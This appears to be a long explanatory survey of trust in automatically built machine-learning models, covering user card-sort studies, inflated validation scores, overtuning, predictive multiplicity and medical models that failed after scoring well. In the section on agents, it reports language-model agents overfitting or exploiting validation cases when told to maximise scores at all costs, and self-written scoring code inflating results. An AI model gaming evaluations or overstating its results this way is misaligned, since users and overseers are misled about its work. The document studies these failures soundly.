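Drozdal and colleagues asked students and data scientists, the usual subjects of this research, to rank 27 cards by how much each mattered for trusting an automatically built model. Knowing how the software had optimised the hyperparameters came last, and being able to edit a pipeline came about 17th. Participants therefore ranked two grounds for trust, evidence about the search and the ability to change the result, well below the score.

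Zöller and colleagues used 24 cards and a more varied group of 16 data scientists, 11 domain experts and nine AutoML researchers. They report each card's average position, where 1 is the most important. Random sorting would have given every card an average of about 12.5.

| Information | Domain experts | Data scientists | AutoML researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
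| Background on what the features mean | 7.9 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Explanation of one prediction | 9.5 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| Explanation of the whole model | 11.5 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| The complete pipeline | 16.2 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| How the software chooses pipelines | 17.5 | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| How the software chooses hyperparameters | 17.8 | 14.7 | 7.7 |

Zöller and colleagues describe explanations of the model's behaviour as the second most important kind of information. Across all 36 participants, the cards for these explanations averaged between 10.0 and 11.3, only slightly better than random. The card for viewing the complete pipeline averaged 10.7, the same as explanations of single predictions. Participants broadly agreed about performance metrics but disagreed about most of the other cards.

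Some of that disagreement comes from people's jobs. AutoML researchers ranked the complete pipeline and how the software chooses pipelines above performance metrics. Domain experts ranked information about the search lowest, because the names of algorithms meant little to them. After performance metrics, they most wanted to know what the features in the data meant. A physician can't tell whether a model uses blood pressure sensibly without knowing when and how it was measured. Data scientists ranked feature descriptions low and said they would explore the data themselves before using AutoML.

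With nine to 16 people in each group, a few unusual rankings can change an average considerably. The groups differed significantly on only eight of the 24 cards. Zöller and colleagues also based their cards partly on the earlier card sort by Drozdal and colleagues, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

### What the cards left out

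All of the prepared cards in the study by Zöller and colleagues began with "view", "know" or "compare". None offered a way to change a model, so participants who wanted one had to think of it themselves and write a new card. Only seven of the 36 participants added any card, and five of those asked to modify candidates and see how their performance changed. Those five are a small share of all participants, which may indicate weak demand, but they are most of those who added a card, which suggests that this was the most obvious omission. The ranking by Drozdal and colleagues is better evidence of how much people want to edit models, because their set included an editing card and people placed it in the lower half.

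Neither ranking of hyperparameter search shows whether people want evidence that the search was sound. A card about how the software picks settings is about how an algorithm works. Someone with no interest in Bayesian optimisation could still very much want to know whether the software had kept the test data separate, or how the chosen model would perform on another hospital's patients. None of the 24 cards in the later study specifically covered either question. If the model's score matters most to people, they ought to care how reliable it is too, but Zöller and colleagues did not ask about this directly.

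Card rankings also depend on what participants already understand. Many of the 36 participants had never heard of AutoML, so each session began with screenshots of a commercial product, and every card came with a description and an example picture. These participants were ranking information they had just learned about and had never used to make a decision.

### When rankings and ratings disagree

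Performance metrics ranked first in the card sort by Drozdal and colleagues, yet 17 of their 20 students would not deploy a model from a display that already included these metrics. A chart of the data or of feature construction changed most of those students' minds. In the later card sort by Zöller and colleagues, similar items ranked near the middle, with an average rank of 13.2 for visualising the input data and 12.0 for knowing how the software derives new features. A designer who added items to a display in order of rank might therefore leave out the charts that changed minds in the loan experiment.

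The results are easier to reconcile given that the two tasks measured different things. In the ranking task, people judged which information matters most, and it is sensible to put the score first because a model that predicts badly is useless whatever else is known about it. The experiment measured the effect of adding information when people could already see the score. Once people know the score, less important information can still determine whether they accept the model.

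This supports the view that users need a good score but often want something more. An experiment, though a small one with students, provides the evidence that a score isn't enough. The evidence that people need a good score comes mainly from rankings, since none of these experimenters hid the score and offered charts instead. That would be worth trying, because if people would deploy a model with attractive charts and no score, designers would have reason to worry about charts.

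The rankings also can't capture influences that people don't notice or wouldn't mention. The tool users in the AutoDS experiment had performance metrics, a list of important features and the code, which covers several items that data scientists rank highly. They were still less confident than people who had spent half an hour writing code, some of it wrong. If Wang and colleagues are right about the reason, the hand-coders' confidence came partly from having done the work. The later card set did not include having built the model oneself, and few people would give that as a reason to trust a medical model.

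Demand for the three further grounds is therefore uneven. Explanations have fairly broad but moderate support. AutoML researchers are strongly interested in how the search works, data scientists less so, and domain experts only slightly. A minority want to change the result, although the later set of cards gave people little opportunity to say so, and the AutoDS participants took that opportunity when they had it.

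### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer work extends these experiments more than it repeats them. In November 2026, *Advancing Cognitive Pairwise Comparisons for Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence and Data Science* cited Drozdal and colleagues for the claim that transparency significantly improves trust, and restated the AutoDS finding that people have less confidence in better automatic models. It summarizes both results fairly but presents them as general facts, without mentioning that the first comes from 20 students looking at screenshots and the second from 30 employees of one company working on a small dataset.

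*Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance* (Tang and Bosch, 2025) is the most useful addition because it measures whether people followed a system when it was right and when it was wrong. Students saw predictions about student outcomes and could accept or reject them. The predictions came with features designed by human experts or constructed by one of two automatic tools, Featuretools and TSFRESH.

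Some features were much easier to understand than others. One expert feature was the number of a student's test scores above the class average. One from Featuretools was the largest value reached by a running count of submitted assignments. One from TSFRESH measured how closely a straight line fitted a student's average number of mouse clicks over successive groups of five actions.

Tang and Bosch measured overcompliance, which is accepting a wrong recommendation, and undercompliance, which is rejecting a right one. Students trusted the expert features more and followed recommendations based on them more often, including to a worrying extent when the recommendations were wrong. With the automatic TSFRESH features, they persistently rejected recommendations that were right. Tang and Bosch had expected more overcompliance with the automatic features, reasoning that people defer to output that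 looks sophisticated. Trust changed little during the experiment, so first impressions seem to have lasted.

Information that people could understand made them more willing to accept a prediction, but it did not reliably help them notice bad ones. The stronger version of the loan experiment would test for this result. If the same happened with a heart disease model, a physician would accept more of its warnings, both correct and false.

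The experiment doesn't show whether people distrust automation itself. The expert features came from people and were also easier to read, so either difference could explain the higher trust. Tang and Bosch could separate the two by giving both groups readable features and telling only one group that a computer had constructed them. Students judging predictions about coursework also have less at stake than a physician or a lender.

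*Engineering Trustworthy Automation* (Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz, 2026) tested a prototype model-building tool designed for novices on 24 people. All of them built a model, but experienced users reported more trust and better understanding than the novices did. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) grouped 20 people doing data-science tasks by their expertise and their trust in delegating work to AI. Seven of the eight experts were classed as trusting, compared with seven of the 12 novices.

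Both results conflict with the impression from the interviews that people with less training accept automatic models more readily. The evidence on both sides is weak. The difference between seven of eight and seven of 12 could easily be chance, and the cut-off for counting as "trusting" was below the group's average. The findings may also be consistent, since a novice may be unsure of a tool but use its model for lack of a better option, while an expert may trust the tool because they know how to check its output.

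Researchers studying AI agents have begun to ask more specific questions about trust. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) includes a questionnaire for biologists who had used an agent called Claude Science. For each of ten stages of an analysis, it covers how confident they are that an agent could do the work well and whether they would use the result without checking it themselves. The second question is closer to a decision than a general rating of trust is, and the answer can differ between stages.

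The same questionnaire covers the material meant to earn trust, such as the code behind a result and a plain-language account of how the agent produced it. For each item, biologists report whether they looked at it during the session, and they can answer that they didn't notice it existed. This question was less necessary in earlier AutoML experiments. In the XAutoML trial, for example, the assigned tasks led participants through every part of the tool, so the results describe people who had looked at all the available evidence. Someone who uses AutoML at work can deploy the top model without looking at any of that evidence.

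## How far the winning score can be believed

Participants in both card-sorting studies ranked performance metrics first, so it matters how reliable those metrics are. Even with clean data and correct code, the winning model's validation score is usually too high, by an amount that can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### Two hundred equally good candidates

Suppose a search tries 200 candidates and scores each of them on the same 500 cases. Suppose also that all 200 are equally good and would be right about 85% of future cases. Their scores will still differ, because the 500 cases contain, by chance, more or fewer of the ones that each candidate gets right. The typical size of this variation is the standard error:

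$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{500}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. A candidate chosen in advance would score 85% on average. The software, however, picks the highest of 200 scores. If the candidates' errors are independent, the highest of 200 scores lies on average about 2.75 standard errors above the middle, so the winner should show about 89.4%. The extra 4.4 points are pure luck, and the model will be right about 85% of new cases like all the others.

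Real candidates tend to fail on the same difficult cases, which reduces the inflation of the winning score. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, four fifths of the variance is shared, so an easy set of cases raises every score together. Only the remaining fifth affects the ranking, and its standard error is $1.6 \times \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.7$ points. Multiplying by 2.75 gives an inflation of about 2 points, so the winner should score about 87%. The shared part can still move that score up or down by a point or more, but it doesn't raise it on average.

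The same calculation with other numbers shows what matters most:

| Candidates | Validation cases | Correlation of errors | Expected score of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 0 | 89.4% |
| 200 | 500 | 0.8 | 87.0% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 90.2% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0 | 87.2% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0 | 86.0% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 85.4% |

Trying five times as many candidates adds less than a point to the winning score's inflation, while using four times as many cases halves it. A small dataset is therefore a bigger worry than a long search.

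In practice some candidates really are better than others, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that part. If the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of $s$ and the independent errors in their scores have a standard deviation of $e$, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

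$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}.$$

With $s$ at 1 point and $e$ at 1.6, the share is about 28%. The winner of 200 would appear to be 5.2 points better than average but would really be about 1.5 points better, so the search would still be worth running. The user would get a model with a reported accuracy of 90.2% that is right 86.5% of the time.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions not used in the selection. When the model chose between versions using only 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the 600. With 256 questions, the difference fell to between 1 and 5 points. AutoML software selects pipelines rather than instructions,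 but it also keeps whatever scores best on a limited set of cases.

More cautious rules for accepting a new version did not lead to better final results than keeping the top scorer. The top scorer can therefore be a reasonable choice even if its score is inflated, and correcting the score won't necessarily lead to a better model.

### When the search moves past its best model

Inflation does no harm to the ranking if it raises every candidate's score equally. A search does worse when it drops a good candidate for a poorer one that had better luck. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, set out to measure how often this happens. They follow the successive leaders of a search, where $\lambda_t^*$ is the candidate with the best validation score after $t$ tries, and write $\text{test}(\lambda)$ for a candidate's true error on new cases. Overtuning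 at time $t$ is

$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*),$$

the current leader's true error minus the lowest true error of any leader so far. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement that the search had made over the first candidate:

$$\widetilde{\text{ot}}_t = \frac{\text{ot}_t}{\text{test}(\lambda_1^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)}.$$

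If a search has three successive leaders with true errors of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.17, overtuning is 0.17 − 0.15 = 0.02. The largest improvement was 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, so relative overtuning is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, meaning the search lost 40% of what it had gained. A user watching the run would see nothing wrong, because the validation score improved each time the lead changed. If the last leader's error had been 0.22, relative overtuning would have been 1.4. Any value above 1 means that the search ended with a worse model than the first one it tried, and Schneider and colleagues call such cases severe.

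They applied these definitions to seven published collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test scores. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had a relative overtuning value below 0.1. About 10% showed severe overtuning. The rates varied widely between collections. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs showed some and over 15% showed severe overtuning.

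These percentages leave out 38.5% of the runs, in which no leader improved on the first candidate's test performance by more than 0.001. Schneider and colleagues excluded them because the formula would divide by zero or by a tiny number. The excluded runs include any in which every later leader did worse on the test than the first candidate, so the 10% is not the share of all searches that end badly. The true share could be higher or lower.

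The measure can also make small losses look large. If a search improves accuracy by 0.2 points and then loses 0.3, relative overtuning is 1.5, although few users would notice the loss. Some of the measured overtuning may be noise, because the researchers could only estimate the true error from a separate test set, and two equally good leaders will rarely get exactly the same estimate.

### What makes overtuning more likely

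To find out what matters, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 runs from one of the seven collections. Each run used random search with 500 tries on one of ten datasets. The runs covered four learning algorithms, three performance measures, three dataset sizes and four ways of computing the validation score.

The learning algorithm had the largest effect on the odds of overtuning. They were about five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for the elastic net, a regularized linear model. Flexible algorithms have more ways to match chance patterns in a validation set. The odds were roughly half as high with 5,000 cases as with 500. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect weakened as the number of tries grew.

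Schneider and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Fabris and Freitas ran auto-sklearn, a complete AutoML system, on 17 datasets. There too, gaps between validation and test scores appeared mainly in datasets with 1,000 cases or fewer. Fabris and Freitas found no significant link between the gap and the number of tries, but a 2025 study of 64 datasets did find one for Bayesian optimisation. It seems a user can't tell from the length of a search alone how far to discount its score.

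In the analysis by Schneider and colleagues, overtuning was slightly more likely with Bayesian optimisation than with random search, but smaller when it occurred. It may be smaller because the statistical model in Bayesian optimisation smooths out noise in the scores, so a single lucky result has less influence on the search.

### Better validation scores

The simplest remedy is a larger validation set, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. But when the data is limited, each case used for validation is unavailable for training, and a clinic with 303 patients has too few for a validation set of 2,000.

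Cross-validation, the rotation through five parts in the heart disease example, uses every case once for validation, whereas a single split uses only the fifth it sets aside. Repeating it with new divisions into five parts also averages out the effect of chance in how the data are divided. In the 14,400 runs, one round of five-part cross-validation lowered the odds of overtuning by about a quarter compared with a single split, and five rounds lowered them by almost 40%. Five rounds require 25 training runs per candidate, while a single split requires one.

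Another option is reshuffling, which means drawing a new split into training and validation cases for each candidate. A fixed split may happen to favour a whole family of similar settings, giving every candidate in it the same undeserved advantage. Drawing new splits makes this less likely. Across all conditions, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning. But it helped in the setting for which earlier researchers had recommended it, where each candidate was scored on a single split using the area under the ROC curve. There it lowered the odds of overtuning by about 23% and led to models with better test performance.

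In that same setting, reshuffling widened the gap between the winner's validation and test scores by about 5 points. This happens because, as in the worked example, candidates scored on different cases have less error in common, so the luckiest one stands out more. Reshuffling can thus help a search choose a better model while making that model's validation score less believable.

Several plausible remedies achieve little. Stopping the search early had only a small effect in the data that Schneider and colleagues examined, perhaps because it also prevents the search from finding better candidates. They cite a 2018 experiment by Lévesque on 118 datasets, in which holding back an extra set of cases just for the final choice made the chosen models worse. The extra set left less data for the search.

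### An honest score for the whole search

None of these methods makes the winner's validation score a fair estimate, because the software still reports the highest of many scores. In *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) warn applied researchers that ordinary cross-validation no longer guarantees an unbiased result once they have used it for tuning.

A locked test set still gives a fair estimate, but an imprecise one when the dataset is small. With the 61 patients set aside in the heart disease example, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 85% of the time would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. Hu and Tang found the same limit. Scoring on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from a reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

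Nested resampling uses every case for testing without letting any case influence the model that it tests. With the 303 heart patients, it would work like this:

1. Divide the patients into five groups of about 61 and put one group aside.
2. Run the entire search on the other 242, with its own cross-validation inside, and let it pick a winner.
3. Score that winner on the group put aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other groups and average the five scores.

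A search over 200 candidates with five-part cross-validation takes 1,000 training runs. Nested resampling repeats this search five times, which takes 5,000 runs, and a final search on all the patients takes another 1,000. The resulting estimate uses 303 predictions instead of 61, and each winning model is scored only on patients whose data were not used to select it.

The five searches may return five different pipelines, and the final search may return a sixth. The average score therefore measures how well the search procedure does with about 242 patients rather than how good any one model is. Sauer and colleagues note that methods researchers usually study the procedure, while applied users want to know about the specific model they will use.

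The procedure also has to include everything anyone tried. Sauer and colleagues point out that people often experiment by hand with ways of filling gaps in the data or selecting features, keep whatever works best and don't think of this as tuning. If they do this before the nested resampling starts, its estimate will also be too high. The same would apply to an AutoML user who looks at the results, removes a feature, searches again and reports the better of the two runs.

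### Why competitions show so little overfitting

Evidence from machine-learning competitions suggests that people can reuse a validation set many times with little harm. The platform Kaggle splits each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants see their score on the public part after every submission and can adapt to it. The private scores decide who wins, and contestants see them only at the end. If contestants had only fitted chance patterns in the public part, their private scores would be clearly lower than their public ones.

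Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting, even though some competitions had tens of thousands of submissions. The two scores differed more among the top submissions than among the rest, but still typically by less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later history of the platform, also describes the two scores as generally moving together, although with considerable variance.

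The exceptions fit the arithmetic above. In most of the competitions with large gaps, the test set was tiny or the organisers had not split it at random. One competition had 400 public and 100 private cases, and another used brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting. With that many cases, the inflation in the worked example would be 1 point for independent errors and less than half a point for correlated ones, which is about what they observed.

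These results don't contradict the findings on overtuning, because they come mostly from larger datasets, and averages over many submissions don't show how lucky a single winner may have been. The Kaggle results can reassure a company with 100,000 loan records but not a clinic with 303 patients. Roelofs and colleagues add that a change in the population between development and use may be a more pressing problem than the reuse of test data.

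### Agents that score their own work

Language-model agents often write their own scoring code, so their validation scores can be wrong for more reasons. Researchers commonly test such agents on *MLE-bench* (2024), which consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. It compares an agent's submission with the private leaderboard and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal by Kaggle's rules. The medal rate is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal.

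In a 2025 experiment, researchers let several agents search as usual, then chose each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. The medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, so the agents had already produced better models than the ones they submitted. Submitting the top three candidates by validation score and counting the best of them recovered about 10 points. During the searches, validation scores kept rising after test performance had levelled off.

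The figure of 9 to 13 points somewhat overstates the loss. Nobody can choose a model by its test score in real use, and a model chosen that way is partly lucky on the test set too. Medals also magnify small differences, because a slightly better score can move a submission across the bronze threshold.

In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, March 2026), a paper about a new agent of that name, some of the same researchers looked for the cause. They suspected unreliable scores more than overfitting. Agents in earlier systems chose their own validation cases, sometimes different ones for each candidate, and reported their own results. A bug could give a worthless candidate a perfect score, and the search would then build on that candidate.

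In AIRA2, a separate program computes every score instead of the agent. Before the search begins, the system divides the labelled data once: 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. The agent never sees the answers for the last two parts. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the agent on 30 competitions and measured its percentile rank, its position on the leaderboard relative to human competitors. This arrangement raised the rank by 13.0 points after 24 hours and by 18.4 after 72. Without it, performance stalled between 24 and 72 hours.

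Test performance kept improving as the search went on, and it made little difference whether the final model was chosen using the search data or the 10% of data that the search had not used. If the agent had been memorising quirks of the search data, models chosen by their score on that data should have become worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent scoring caused most of the earlier decline. AIRA2's choices were still about 4 percentile points below choices made by test score.

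This is good evidence that the problem can be fixed, but the new arrangement fixed the split, hid the answers and replaced the agent's scoring code all at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. A fixed split helped here, while reshuffling helped in one of the settings that Schneider and colleagues studied, but the two cases differ. Schneider and colleagues scored every candidate with the same correct code, whereas the agents' scores also differed because of bugs and home-made validation methods.

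It makes little difference to a user whether memorised data or an inconsistent procedure made the score too high, since in both cases the model performs worse than the agent reports.

Agents have improved greatly since these experiments. *Pro² Agent* (November 2026) describes an agent that won medals in 57 of the 75 competitions (76.0%) when given 48 hours for each. Because medals depend on the private leaderboard, this is real progress in building models, but it doesn't show whether the agent's own validation scores are accurate.

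Some developers now build a check into the agent. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) applies an agent to aerospace control problems. The system measures how much results vary when only the random starting values change. After the search ends, it retrains the winning configuration with new starting values and accepts it only if it still wins by a fixed margin. This can detect a configuration that won through luck in training. For an ordinary dataset, it would not detect one that won through luck in the choice of validation cases unless those cases were new too.

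Outsiders often can't repeat such a check. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that 83% of the 24 research systems they examined released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. A reader who sees only the final result may not know whether it was the best of three attempts or of 300.

### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

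Agents that try hundreds of models against the same validation data overfit less than theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose that this is because successful strategies can be described briefly in familiar terms, such as a type of network, a training method and a batch size. A description that short can contain little information specific to one validation set.

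One experiment used agents based on Claude Opus on eight datasets. The first agent searched for a good model using validation scores. A second summarised the first agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A third received only this summary and the training data, without the validation data or the first agent's code. At 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had improved its score, the third agent's result was within 5% of the first agent's or better.

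In another version, the searching agent learned only whether each new model beat the previous best, with no score attached. It did as well as or slightly better than an agent with full scores on all eight datasets. So little information about the validation data reached the agent that Bertran and colleagues could calculate a guarantee. If a search can end in at most $M$ different models and there are $n$ validation cases, then with probability $1-\delta$ the validation and true error rates of all of them differ by no more than

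$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

An agent with 50 submissions that stops at its seventh improvement can receive about 14 million different sequences of answers. The formula uses only the logarithm of this number, $M$, so the guarantee remains useful. With 5,000 validation cases, it limits the gap to 4.7 points at the last improvement, and a sharper version of the formula lowers that limit further. The observed gaps were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

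Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their explanation fail. They gave agents direct access to the validation cases and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. In several tasks they made cheating easier by using smaller validation sets or wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Another agent, given a 128-token summary, failed to reproduce the score at all 38 of these checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64. Apparently, a new agent could copy a good strategy from a short summary, but not an advantage that came from exploiting particular validation cases.

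A short description does not make a score reliable if there are few validation cases. In the worked example, eight bits are enough to identify the winner among the 200 candidates, but its score was still 4.4 points too high. The validation sets in these experiments had at least 5,000 cases. With 242 patients, the same guarantee for 50 submissions would have a margin of about 21 points, which is too wide to be useful to a physician. The guarantee also does not cover the possibility that a language model saw some of the validation data during its original training.

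### Equal scores, different predictions

Even if a search avoids all these problems and accurately scores two candidates as correct for 85% of patients, they may be wrong about different patients. In the extreme case, they share no mistakes and disagree about 30 patients in every 100.

Models with the same accuracy can make different predictions about the same person. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) call this predictive multiplicity in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Their example has four equal groups of people and four simple models. Each model is wrong about a different group and right about the other three, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree about half the people, and everyone's prediction depends on which model someone picks. With more data of the same kind, the four models would still be tied.

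Researchers often call a set of models that perform almost equally well a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Marx and colleagues start from a baseline model $h_0$ and take the set $S$ of all models whose error rate is at most a chosen amount higher, such as 1 percentage point. They then measure two things over $n$ people:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)].$$

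Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one near-tied model contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single near-tied model replaced the baseline.

Marx and colleagues computed ambiguity and discrepancy for linear models that predict whether people will be arrested again. On data about 5,380 people from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used by US courts, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17% among models within 1 point of the best accuracy. Switching to an almost equally accurate model could therefore reverse the prediction for about one person in six. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across eight datasets. Ambiguity also varied by race on a dataset about violent crime, where near-tied models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians.

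These are worst cases, because the researchers used an optimisation method that searches all possible linear models for disagreement. When they instead fitted 1,100 models by varying the settings of logistic regression, which is closer to an ordinary search, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%. An AutoML system that also tries trees and neural networks might find more disagreement, but they did not test that. The baseline models were also wrong about a third of the time. Discrepancy can't exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus the permitted difference, so its upper limit is lower when the baseline is more accurate.

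A validation score usually can't show which of such models is better. If two candidates disagree about 17% of cases, the difference between their scores on 500 cases has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a 1-point lead could easily be due to chance. It would take about 6,800 cases for that lead to equal two standard errors, and the models would still disagree about 17% of them.

Many medical models give a risk rather than a yes or no. For these, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) defines a viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any near-tied model gives one person. If a patient's range for the risk of death spans the treatment threshold, whether that patient is treated depends on which model is chosen.

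Choosing by a second criterion may help, as it did for the data scientists who preferred a slightly less accurate model with lower group disparity, but it doesn't always leave a single model. Marx and colleagues compared near-tied models on the COMPAS data by how even their accuracy was between ethnic groups, and 102 were within 1% of the best on that measure. Near-tied models can also give different explanations for the same prediction.

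Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy alongside the test error, so that the people affected can have a say. They don't recommend a general rule for choosing among the models, but they suggest that developers might give a favourable prediction to anyone on whom the models disagree, or decide not to deploy a model at all. Alice, the physician who preferred the runner-up, could more simply list the patients on whom her two models disagree and examine those patients herself.

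## Medical models that scored well and then failed

The methods in the previous section for getting an honest score, including nested resampling, assume that future patients will resemble those in the dataset. A randomly chosen test set comes from the same scanners, billing office and doctors as the training data. If a model relies on some peculiarity of that hospital, the peculiarity will also raise its score on the test set.

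None of the models in the cases below came from AutoML software. But their faults came from the data or from the way people computed the score, so software that ranks candidate models by score could have selected models with the same faults.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

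Another method in the project produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their death rate below that of other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would withhold the treatment that had kept asthmatics' death rate low.

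The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

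Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a more flexible model that people can still read. It has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $p$ is the probability of death, each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one feature changes the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ shows the joint effect of a pair of features. A physician can look at each curve separately and redraw or delete it. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843).

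The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that the old neural network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed these patterns because the rule-based method happened not to produce rules about them.

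A test score could not reveal this fault, since the asthmatics in the test set had also received intensive care. Correcting the asthma term would, if anything, make the score worse. Testing on data from another hospital would probably not have helped either if its doctors treated asthmatics the same way. Someone reading an explanation of the model did find the problem, but only because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. An audit of how doctors had treated each group of patients could also have found it.

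Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. In the 2022 slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the uncorrected model a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to know what will happen to patients under normal care.

No hospital used the neural networks to decide whom to admit, so the case is a near miss. No one inspected the networks to confirm that they had learned the asthma rule. The case shows that a high score can hide a dangerous pattern, but not how often this happens.

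### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it for use on patients. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. The model, a form of logistic regression, recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the risk is high.

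Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Researchers at the University of Michigan then externally validated the model, which means they tested it on patients from a place or period not used to develop it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

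In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains why the tool's accuracy fell short of Epic's claims. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when.

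The model's predictors also included antibiotics, which can cause data leakage. This happens when a model has access, during development or testing, to information that would be unavailable or useless when someone needs the prediction. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders antibiotics. At 2.15 the model recalculates the risk, and the order pushes it above the alert threshold. At 4 pm a blood test confirms organ damage, and the researchers take this as the start of sepsis. By that measure, the model gave almost two hours' warning, but the doctor was already treating the patient when the alert arrived.

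The Michigan researchers did not count scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Some of the drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore comes from a stricter definition of success, and some may come from differences between hospitals, but the study doesn't separate the two. Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients. An audit of the predictors and the outcome definition could have found this problem before anyone tested the model at another hospital.

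Epic responded that a higher alert threshold would be appropriate for doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more cases of sepsis. It would not change the AUC, which summarises performance over all thresholds.

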